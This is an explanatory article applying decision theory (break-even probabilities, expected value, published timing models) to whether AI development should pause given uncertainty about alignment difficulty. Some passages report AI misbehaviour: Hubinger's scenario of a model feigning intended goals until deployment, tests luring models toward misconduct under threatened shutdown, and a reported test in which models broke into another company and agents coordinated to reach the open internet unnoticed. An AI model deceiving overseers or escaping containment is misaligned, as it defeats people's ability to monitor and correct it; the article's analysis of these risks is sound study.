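# Decision rules for uncertainty about how hard AI alignment is: break-even probabilities, maximin and minimax regret

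## The choice between caution and speed when alignment may be hard or easy

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Researchers disagree about how difficult this will be for systems much more capable than today's, and companies and governments have to decide how fast to build such systems before anyone knows the answer. Delay sacrifices years of medical and economic benefit if alignment is easy, but haste could lead to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI if alignment is hard.

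Decision theory is the study of how to choose when results depend on unknown facts. It describes such a problem in terms of acts, states and payoffs. Acts are the options open to the chooser, states are ways the world might be whatever the chooser does, and a payoff is the value of one act in one state. A decision rule is a procedure for using these to choose an act, and different rules can lead to different acts.

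Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma for Risky Emerging Technologies*, gave an early statement of the problem, in which a society must decide whether to use a technology that would greatly improve human life but might destroy civilisation. One of his precedents is the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which some of the physicists worried would ignite the atmosphere. They thought the chance exceptionally small and went ahead with the test, although they wrote that further work on the question was highly desirable.

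The options in 2026 range from racing (developing as fast as possible) through pacing (slowing development under rules) to pausing (stopping work on the most capable "frontier" models for a time). A laboratory can pause its own training runs, or several can slow down together. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman, head of Anthropic's rival, told staff he was open to slowing OpenAI's pace, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

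### What makes a world hard or easy

In an easy world, ordinary safety work suffices. In a hard world, fast development of advanced AI probably ends in catastrophe.

Whether alignment is hard or easy depends largely on how well people can check a model's behaviour. Developers today correct a model by observing its behaviour and training against the faults they find. Hubinger (2025), who leads a safety team at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that this works only while people can tell good conduct from bad, and that they will lose this ability once a system's actions become too complex to follow. Hubinger is also concerned with motives, since a model may behave well under observation for reasons that don't ensure it will behave well elsewhere.

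Hubinger worries most about a catastrophe that starts with training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, which companies have a commercial reason to do. In his account, this training rewards models for gathering resources and influence, and enough of it produces a system with long-term goals of its own. Most such systems would do best by pretending to have the goals their developers want until deployment. After that pretence begins, training no longer corrects the system's goals, because its behaviour already gets the highest reward. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance that this route would prove catastrophic at 20–25%. Nearly two years later he still considered it the most concerning route, and thought that developers had barely begun the kind of training that would test it.

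Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, argues that alignment is easy. On his account, language models learn a working sense of good and bad from the human text in their initial training. Later training easily steers them towards good conduct, and each aligned model can help people supervise its successor. He thinks today's tools "will probably suffice", though he admits some doubt.

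At the other end of the range of views, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book that loss of control is the default result of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In a passage that Lawfare quotes, they write that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds such a system with methods resembling current ones. They stress that modern AI is "grown, not crafted", meaning that engineers run a training process over billions of numbers but do not design the result.

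Treating alignment as either hard or easy simplifies something closer to a scale. In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), Anthropic held that alignment could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. It described optimistic scenarios, in which existing techniques are largely enough; intermediate ones, in which catastrophe is plausible but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can avert it; and pessimistic ones, in which nobody can control a system far more capable than its makers, so nobody should build one. Hubinger uses a scale by Chris Olah, also of Anthropic, that runs from building a steam engine through the Apollo programme to settling P versus NP, an open problem in mathematics. He considers it a real possibility that alignment is as hard as Apollo and is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

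Martin (2023), in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, ranked the possible levels of difficulty by which technique would be enough to align AI. At level 2, human feedback on a model's behaviour is enough. At level 6, developers need tools that can detect deception in a system's internal workings, and at level 9 they would have to abandon deep learning, the method behind today's leading models. At level 10, alignment is impossible. Martin marks a break after level 3, beyond which good behaviour no longer shows that a system is safe, and this is a reasonable place to divide easy worlds from hard ones. The hard side then includes Anthropic's intermediate scenarios as well as its pessimistic ones, because hurrying is a bad idea when only a long, concentrated effort would succeed.

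### The running table

The table below reduces the choice to two acts and two states. Its numbers are illustrative and estimate nothing.

| | Easy world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|
| Fast development | 100 | 0 |
| Pause | 80 | 60 |

Fast development in an easy world scores 100, the top of the scale, because safety work succeeds and the benefits arrive early. This is a little generous, since careless developers could cause a catastrophe even in an easy world. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* includes an off-the-cuff estimate of a 10% chance of extinction from misaligned AI even at that level of difficulty.

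Fast development in a hard world scores 0, the value for catastrophe. By definition, catastrophe is probable rather than certain in this case, so a more precise table would give this cell a slightly higher number.

A pause in an easy world scores 80. It loses 20 points because, during the wait, people die of diseases that AI-assisted medicine would have cured, and other dangers persist that a well-aligned system might have removed. Abstaining from advanced AI would be more dangerous than building it in a case Baum considers, where the AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone but humanity without it has a 60% chance of dying out from something else.

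The last cell, a pause in a hard world, gets 60. Researchers gain time, and the catastrophe does not happen in the meantime. The figure is lower than 80 because the benefits of AI come much later or never, and the pause might end before anyone has solved the problem. The figure depends on the pause holding, which rivals may prevent.

One act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Someone with a dominant act can choose it without probabilities or any further decision rule. Neither act dominates here, because fast development is better by 20 in an easy world and a pause is better by 60 in a hard one. Martin makes the same point without numbers, noting that strategies that are beneficial and even necessary in an easy scenario could cause an existential catastrophe in a hard one.

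Changing one payoff in the table could make either option dominant. If waiting did no harm, a pause would be worth 100 in an easy world and would dominate fast development. If a pause only postponed the catastrophe by a few years, it would be worth about 0 in a hard world, and fast development would dominate. Someone can therefore be certain that alignment is hard and still oppose a pause, because they think it would achieve nothing.

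Dominance reasoning also needs states that do not depend on the act chosen. "Alignment is hard" is such a state because it is a fact about the technology, whereas "AI causes a catastrophe" depends partly on what people do. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, calling the risk "very elastic to how much people try".

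### Risk, uncertainty and the experts' numbers

The next step is to weigh the two worlds by their probabilities, if anyone can supply them. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Under this second condition, now called Knightian uncertainty, a chooser can list the possible outcomes but has no basis for assigning a probability to each. John Maynard Keynes gave as examples the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. In intermediate cases, the chooser knows only that a probability lies within a range, such as 10% to 20%.

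An old suggestion for such cases is to treat every possibility as equally likely, but the probability of a hard world then depends on how one lists the possibilities, even when the evidence about AI is the same. With two states, easy and hard, the probability is 1/2. With Anthropic's three scenarios, two of which count as hard, it is 2/3. With Martin's ten levels, where those above the third count as hard, it is 7/10.

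Expert opinion is the other obvious source. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In 2023 it asked them how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 respondents. AI Impacts asked the general question again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% at least 25%.

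These views come from people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 of their addresses, received replies from about a tenth, and analyzed 1,580 of the responses. Staff at frontier companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less in these venues.

Individual estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun below 0.01%, Yoshua Bengio at 20%, Paul Christiano at 46% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, and warns that people who give such figures do not all mean the same thing by "doom". In September 2026 Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, called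 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" that same week but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Even a reliable figure of this kind would not be the probability of a hard world, which is what the running table needs. Write *p* for that probability, *h* for the chance of catastrophe in a hard world given what people will actually do, and *e* for the chance in an easy world. Then

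probability of catastrophe = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *e*.

Two respondents can both give the median answer of 10% and still disagree by a factor of four about how likely alignment is to be hard. If *e* is set to 0 for simplicity, a respondent who expects companies to race, and so puts *h* at 80%, must believe that *p* is 12.5%. A respondent who expects the world to slow down in time, and so puts *h* at 20%, must believe that *p* is 50%.

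The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can count past accidents and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from known laws, but extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and no one has a record of forecasting comparable events that would show whose judgement to trust. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable.

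The AI Impacts survey's own results give the critics some support. Respondents put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098 as the date for the same odds. AI Impacts cannot fully explain why such similar questions produced answers 56 years apart, and if wording can shift a date that much, it can presumably shift a probability in a similar way.

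The criticism is a strong objection to any single number, but it does not show that alignment is unlikely to be hard. Everyone still has to choose, because continuing at full speed is one of the options in the table, as is stopping.

### Evidence from 2026

A finding is evidence about how hard alignment is only insofar as it would be more likely if alignment were easy than if it were hard, or the reverse. A result that is twice as likely if alignment is easy halves the odds that it is hard. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. To the extent that this is right, good behaviour by current models is weak evidence that alignment is easy.

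AI models have shown a fair amount of good behaviour. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes how Anthropic, where Leike leads alignment research, tests its models. One AI agent tries to lure the model into misconduct, for instance by confronting it with imminent shutdown, and another model judges the result. On this measure, which Leike calls very imperfect, Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's also improved. Simple additions to the training data nearly eliminated one family of failures.

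Leike still describes this as alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce. For the hard part, he plans to build an automated alignment researcher, a model that is as good as people at this research and can be trusted to do it on its own. He thinks such a system is close. But his team made little progress in 2025 on tasks whose results are hard to grade, and much alignment research consists of such tasks.

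Garriga-Alonso would give current models' good behaviour more weight. He argues that these models are too weak to hide a scheme in their written reasoning, and nobody has caught them plotting to take over, so they probably have no inclination to do so. Hubinger would reply that the training most likely to produce that inclination has hardly begun. Neither disputes the observations, but they disagree about what we should expect to see at this stage if alignment is hard.

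In late July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Insider.gr reports that OpenAI and METR, an independent research group, later described how hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. An optimist can class this as a containment failure whose faults developers can find and train away, while a pessimist will put more weight on the researchers' not knowing about it at the time. The incident is stronger evidence about the quality of oversight at one company than about how hard alignment is.

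In the simplest model in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), the world has *N* possible states, and people assign each a value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the AI system's values differ from theirs in at most a fraction β of the states. The system has unlimited power and steers the world towards the state it values most. If people give no state the maximum value of 1, a system that satisfies the guarantee can still choose the worst state exactly when β ≥ 1/*N*, meaning that the guarantee allows an error about at least one state.

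The paper's example is a railway junction with four settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. A system that assigns the same values to the first three but 1 to the collision is wrong about only one setting in four, yet it will choose the collision. The theorem shows that such values can pass the test, but not how often real training would produce them. The threshold for β rises if people regard several states as perfect.

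Specialists have revised their views of AI risk in opposite directions over the year. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, Transformer reports. In September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

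With both worlds still open and no agreed probability for either, the choice depends on the rule. The main candidates are these:

- Expected value: multiply each payoff by the probability of its state, add up the results for each act and take the act with the higher total, so that the choice turns on whether a hard world is more likely than some break-even probability.
- Maximin: take the act whose worst outcome is least bad.
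- Minimax regret: work out how far each act falls short of the best available act in each state, and take the act whose largest shortfall is smallest.
- Rules for a range of probabilities: keep every probability the evidence allows, and compare the acts across the whole range.
- Robust decision making: test policies over many simulated futures, and look for one that does acceptably in most of them.

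## Expected value and the probability at which caution pays

Suppose the probability of a hard world is 10%. In the running table, fast development then has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, and a pause has 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78, so fast development is better under the expected-value rule. At 50%, fast development has an expected value of 50 and a pause has 70, so the pause is better. The break-even probability, at which the two expected values are equal, is between 10% and 50%.

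### Deriving the break-even probability

As before, *p* is the probability of a hard world. Write *c* for what caution loses in an easy world and *b* for what it gains in a hard one. Someone who chooses caution over speed gains *b* with probability *p* and loses *c* with probability 1 − *p*. Caution therefore has the higher expected value when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

Adding *p* × *c* to both sides and dividing by *b* + *c* gives the rule:

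caution pays when *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

In the running table, *c* is 100 − 80 = 20 and *b* is 60 − 0 = 60, so the break-even probability is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. At that probability, both acts have an expected value of 75.

Doctors use the same calculation to decide on treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic formula for the threshold probability as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who does not. With *B* = 60 and *H* = 20, the threshold is again 25%. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill and they have to act quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they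 start chemotherapy.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) applies similar reasoning to AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He argues that the more damage a failure could do, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. Hospitals accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and anyone who wants to set aside extinction risk from AI should likewise have to meet a very high standard of proof. The formula supports this to the extent that a worse catastrophe increases *b*. But *b* is the gain from caution, which may be much smaller than the damage from the catastrophe.

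### What a pause costs and what it achieves

To see where *b* comes from, we can split the payoffs into five quantities:

- *V* is the value at stake, meaning what the future is worth if nothing goes wrong.
- *d* is the chance of catastrophe if developers go at full speed in a hard world.
- *r* is the share of that risk which a pause removes.
- *c* is the cost of the pause in delayed benefits, in the same units as *V*.
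- *k* is the chance that the pause itself causes the loss of *V*, for instance by handing the lead to a reckless rival.

In this version *c* covers only the delay. The whole loss from caution in an easy world is now *c* + *kV*.

Fast development risks *V* with probability *p* × *d*, so its expected value is

*V* − *pdV*.

A pause reduces that risk by the share *r*, but it costs *c* + *kV* whether the world is easy or hard. Its expected value is

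*V* − *pd*(1 − *r*)*V* − *c* − *kV*.

The pause is better by *pdrV* − *c* − *kV*, which is positive when

*p* > (*c* + *kV*) / (*drV*).

The numerator is the loss from pausing, and the denominator is the loss a pause would be expected to prevent if alignment turned out to be hard. For simplicity, the formula leaves out catastrophes in a world where alignment is easy, and it adds the risk from the pause to the other risks without adjusting for the small chance that both occur. If a pause also prevented some of those catastrophes in the easy world, the threshold would be a little lower.

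This example again uses illustrative numbers: *V* = 100, *d* = 0.8, *r* = 0.25, *c* = 3 and *k* = 0.02. The pause loses 3 points to delay and 2 to added risk, or 5 in total. In a hard world, it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 60%, a gain of 20 points. The break-even probability is 5/20, or 25%.

The running table has the same threshold although it describes a very different pause, one that loses 20 points and removes 80% of a catastrophe that would otherwise be certain. Two people can therefore agree on the 25% threshold for caution while one is thinking of a measure with a small downside and a small benefit and the other of a measure where both are large.

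### How the threshold moves

The table below changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values. The last column gives the input value at which the threshold reaches 100%. Beyond that value, a pause would not be worthwhile even for someone certain that alignment is hard.

| Input | Central value | Threshold at a lower value | Threshold at a higher value | A pause cannot pay if |
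|---|---|---|---|---|
| *V*, value at stake | 100 | 40% at 50 | 17.5% at 200 | *V* is below about 17 |
| *d*, chance of catastrophe at full speed in a hard world | 0.8 | 50% at 0.4 | 20% at 1 | *d* is below 0.2 |
| *r*, share of the risk removed | 0.25 | 50% at 0.125 | 12.5% at 0.5 | *r* is below 0.0625 |
| *c*, cost of delay | 3 | 17.5% at 1.5 | 40% at 6 | *c* is above 18 |
| *k*, risk from the pause | 0.02 | 20% at 0.01 | 35% at 0.04 | *k* is above 0.17 |

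The effectiveness of the pause matters as much as the danger it is meant to reduce, since halving either *r* or *d* doubles the threshold. If *r* is zero, the pause loses 5 points and prevents no harm, so it is the worse choice at every probability, however bad the catastrophe would be. Price's principle helps us decide which dangers deserve attention, but not whether a particular remedy works.

Raising *V* lowers the threshold, but with these inputs the threshold stays above 10% however large *V* becomes, because the pause also puts *V* at risk.

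Of the five inputs, *r* is probably the hardest to estimate. The economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how regulators might slow AI development, stresses that extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection, and that nobody has measured how productive that research is.

A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), gives a rough sense of how much this matters, using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human experts in 18 months. The chance of catastrophe over that period is 75% at full speed and about 40% under a strict safety regime. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause produces the same reduction in risk, which means that a year of research multiplies the danger at every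 later stage by about 0.36. Gan stresses that the figures describe a scenario and are not estimates.

Suppose this scenario describes a hard world, and the downside of the pause is still 5 points. The pause saves 35 points, so it is worthwhile if the probability of a hard world is above 5/35, or 14%. If the year of research produced only half as much knowledge, it would multiply the later danger by about 0.6 instead of 0.36. The chance of catastrophe would then fall only to about 56%, and the threshold would rise to 27%. With a quarter of the knowledge, the threshold would be 54%. Someone who puts the probability of a hard world at 40% should therefore favor the pause in the first two cases and oppose it in the last.

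The effect of a pause may also depend on how hard alignment is. A few extra years could be decisive if the problem resembles the Apollo programme, but would achieve little if it resembles P versus NP. Suppose that half of all hard worlds are like Apollo, with *d* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.45, and the other half are nearly hopeless, with *d* = 1 and *r* = 0.05. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.25, as in the worked example. But the pause now removes 27 points of expected loss in one half and 5 in the other. The average reduction is 16 points, rather than the 20 given by multiplying the average *d* by the average *r*, so the threshold rises from 25% to 31%.

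Part of *k* comes from AI itself. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan separates the danger of operating existing models, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which comes with each advance in capability. During a pause, the training danger stops but the operating danger continues.

Rivals can also increase *k*. When Gan assumes a racing follower in *Agreements Have a Clock*, some rules that slow the leading country lower that country's chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the world's overall chance of one. These rules delay the leader late in the period, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. A pause with that effect adds more risk than it removes, so no value of *p* would justify it.

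### A hard world and a catastrophe are different events

Public estimates nearly always give the chance of catastrophe rather than the chance of a hard world, so they must be compared with a different threshold. At full speed the chance of catastrophe is *p* × *d*, and caution has the higher expected value when this exceeds (*c* + *kV*) / (*rV*). In the worked example the threshold is 5/25, or 20%, which is equivalent to a 25% chance of a hard world.

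Mixing up the two break-even lines can lead to the wrong answer. Suppose a minister puts the probability of a hard world at 30%, which makes the chance of catastrophe at full speed 24%. Both numbers favour a pause, because the line is 25% for a hard world and 20% for catastrophe. If the minister's staff compare the 24% with the 25% line, they will recommend speed.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors about a similar mistake. A doctor deciding whether to give blood thinners to a patient who has had a clot wants to know how likely another one is. The new clot is both the disease in question and the harm the drug is meant to prevent, so a doctor who enters it as both a probability and an outcome counts it twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues recommend assuming that the patient has the underlying condition and using a separate threshold for the outcome, equal to the harm of treatment divided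 by the share of the risk that treatment removes. This threshold has the same form as the 20% line and is never higher than the threshold for the disease.

Some models avoid this difficulty. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, assumes that misaligned AI causes extinction immediately, so *d* is 1 and the two probabilities are equal.

A forecast of catastrophe also depends on what the forecaster expects people to do. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if countries cooperate on a ten-year slowdown and at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The estimates differ more than tenfold even though one person made both, with the same view of how hard alignment is. If the minister expects governments to step in and therefore puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, that estimate isn't a reason for them not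 to step in, because it is low only on the assumption that they will.

The same ambiguity affects surveys. The AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment did not specify how cautious developers would be. The organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience a version of it that added the condition that AI development goes "unimpeded". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 50.5% before the event, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey. The added condition may explain some of the gap, but so may the audience's choice to attend a talk on the subject and the more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

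Advocates of restraint often cite probabilities of catastrophe without separating them from the probability that alignment is hard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Dario Amodei's 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, and a survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The post *Stop talking about p(doom)* adds that one person's figure may be the chance of dying within ten years, and another's the chance of dying if superintelligence is ever built.

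The difference can reverse a recommendation. The two imagined respondents both gave a 10% chance of catastrophe, but under the running table, the one who put the probability of a hard world at 12.5% should favour speed, while the one who put it at 50% should favour a pause.

### What the method needs, and what it spares the user

Expected value needs payoffs on a cardinal scale, where the sizes of the gaps matter as well as the order. The outcomes in the running table are worth 100, 80, 60 and 0. If the value of a pause in a hard world fell from 60 to 5, the order would stay the same, but the break-even probability would rise from 25% to 20/25, or 80%. Multiplying every payoff by ten would not change the break-even probability, because it depends only on the ratio of *c* to *b*.

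Such a scale is hard to agree on when one outcome is extinction. Baum imagines an AI with a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of doubling the human population without lowering anyone's quality of life. If value is proportional to population, launching the AI is as good as not launching it, and a 51% chance of success would justify the launch. If success would multiply the population by ten, the launch would be justified at any risk of extinction below 90%. Many people would refuse that gamble, possibly because they do not think ten times as many people would be ten times as good.

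The method also needs a single probability for a hard world, although the user doesn't have to know it exactly. Government agencies face a similar problem when they cannot put a figure on a regulation's benefits. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends that they ask how large the benefits would have to be to justify the costs. One of his examples is an American rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The government expected the rule to cost $546–620 million and could put a value on only $265–396 million of its benefits. The benefits it could not price included sparing parents the anguish of running over their own children. Officials could still judge whether these benefits were worth more than the gap of roughly $200 million.

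A break-even probability simplifies the choice about AI in the same way. Someone who accepts the running table doesn't need to decide whether the probability of a hard world is 40% or 70%, because a pause is better in both cases. Treating every listed level of difficulty as equally likely gave 1/2, 2/3 or 7/10, depending on the list. That is a poor way to estimate a probability, but all three results are above the break-even probability of 25%.

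If users cannot tell whether the probability is above or below the break-even point, Sunstein suggests stating the conditions under which the policy would be justified and what information is missing. In the worked example, they could say that a pause is justified if alignment has at least a 25% chance of being hard, provided that the pause removes a quarter of the risk and loses no more than 5 points. A critic can then say which of these conditions is false.

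In *Breaking Bad?* (2014), the legal scholar Daniel Farber is less confident in break-even analysis. He accepts that judging whether a risk is above a cutoff is easier than estimating it exactly. But agencies use break-even analysis when they know little, and he doubts that people who cannot make a good estimate will set good upper and lower limits. Officials who have approved similar projects for years without an accident tend to treat a rare disaster as impossible. He mentions the failure to foresee that a tsunami could cause a nuclear meltdown.

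Farber also warns against asking only whether a risk is more likely than not to exceed the cutoff. Suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that the right value of *p* is 10% and a 40% chance that it is 60%. The value is probably below the 25% cutoff. But expected value depends on the average, which is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 30%, so it favours a pause. An official who will say only that *p* is between 10% and 60%, and declines to weight the values in that range, cannot use expected value to decide.

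## Break-even probabilities in published models of advanced AI

Several economists and philosophers have calculated how much risk advanced AI would be worth, using inputs they consider realistic. The highest acceptable risk of human extinction ranges from about 0.001% to 97%, depending on the model. The results differ because of assumptions about what AI would bring, who would benefit and what would happen otherwise. They have little to do with how dangerous the researchers think AI is, because each model calculates how much danger would be worth accepting.

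These thresholds apply to the chance of catastrophe, which the models treat as extinction, not to the chance that alignment is hard. If a hard world has an 80% chance of catastrophe, as in the earlier worked example, a 33% threshold for catastrophe is equivalent to a 42% threshold for a hard world. The 97% threshold has no equivalent, because even someone certain that alignment is hard would put the chance of catastrophe at only 80%. Anyone who accepts the 97% threshold should therefore prefer launching to never launching, however likely they think a hard world is.

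### Launching now or never

The 97% comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which examines how launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would change the life expectancy of everyone now alive. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his early warnings about AI, takes a person-affecting view in this paper, counting only people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal view, which would also count people who may exist later, for future work. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering risky surgery, since everyone now alive will die within decades if medicine stays roughly as it is.

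Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%.

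The threshold is much lower if the medical gains are modest. Suppose superintelligence adds only 20 years, so people can expect 60 instead of 40. The condition is then (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, so launching increases life expectancy only if the risk *x* is below one third. If life after the launch were also twice as good, each of the 60 years would count double and the threshold would rise to two thirds.

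Discounting the future at 3% a year also lowers the threshold, from 97% to 44%. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Most of the 1,400 years are so far away that they hardly count, whereas the years people would lose in a failed launch are close.

### Launching later

Bostrom's next model allows people to wait. Safety research reduces the risk of a launch by a fixed percentage every year, but in the meantime people go on dying at 2.5% a year. Write *m*₀ for the death rate before a launch, *m*₁ for the rate after a successful one, and *s* for the rate at which research reduces the risk. Without discounting, his solution implies that people should launch once the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

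(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*).

If the risk is already below this level, they should launch at once. The table applies his formulas to an initial risk of 50%.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait without discounting | Wait with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | 29 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years | 11 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Without discounting, both very slow and very fast research progress favour an early launch. If research cuts the risk by 1% a year, a decade of it lowers the risk only from 50% to 45%, while more than a fifth of the people now alive die. At 90% a year, research removes nearly all the danger in under two years, so there is no reason to wait longer. Long waits are best at intermediate rates, when research reduces the risk substantially but takes years to do so.

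The middle row also shows that comparing only immediate launch with never launching can be misleading. At a 50% risk, which is far below the 97% threshold, launching immediately gives an expected 700 years of life and never launching gives 40, but waiting nine years gives about 910.

Discounting usually favours a longer wait, as in the last column. It can shorten the wait if life after a launch would be much better than life now, because impatient people want the better life sooner. In the middle row, if life after the launch were better beyond any limit, the best wait would be about nine years without discounting and under four years with it.

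In Bostrom's more detailed model, safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. He often finds it best to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also adds safety tests that can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even these crude tests are useful, as long as the people in charge are willing to launch sooner when a system passes and later when it fails.

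Bostrom warns that real pauses may go wrong in ways his timing models leave out. Development could move to less scrupulous groups or into secret military programmes, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

He also cites a simpler timing model by Binder (2021), which concerns humanity's survival rather than the lives of individuals. In this model, the risk of waiting is that something other than AI destroys humanity first. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage increase in the chance of surviving the launch has fallen to the yearly rate of that background risk. Before then, another year of research raises humanity's overall chance of survival.

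Binder's condition is met when the launch risk equals *m* / (*m* + *s*), where *m* is now the yearly risk of extinction from other causes and *s* is the steady rate at which research reduces the launch risk. Suppose that *m* is 0.1% and research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year. Humanity should then wait until the risk is down to about 0.9%, which takes 38 years from a starting point of 50%. In Bostrom's model, the same research progress leads to a launch after nine years, at a risk of 19%. The main difference is that 2.5% of the people now alive die during each year of delay in his model, while a year's delay in this example carries only a 0.1% chance of extinction.

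### How fast extra wealth loses its value

Economists have mostly modelled the gain from AI as higher consumption. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) supposes that advanced AI would make consumption grow by 10% a year, with a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Society decides how many years to use it, and survivors keep the higher consumption for good.

One more year is worthwhile as long as

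chance of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ growth in consumption.

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. This value is about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 by the usual estimates and average consumption is around $40,000. With growth of 10% and a 1% risk, society should continue with AI until the value reaches 10, which eventually happens because the value rises as people become richer.

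How long society should run the AI depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a coefficient of 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times higher and the total risk of extinction is 33%. At a coefficient of 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. At 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

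Even the log result depends heavily on the assumed risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth five years of consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so in all three cases the best choice is not to use the AI at all.

Faster growth makes little difference when the coefficient is 2 or more, because welfare then has a ceiling. With Jones's figures and a coefficient of 2, the average American already has 6 of a possible 7 units of welfare. A gamble on infinite consumption would therefore be worthwhile only if (1 − *x*) × 7 > 6, which means that *x*, the risk of extinction, would have to be below 1/7, or about 14%.

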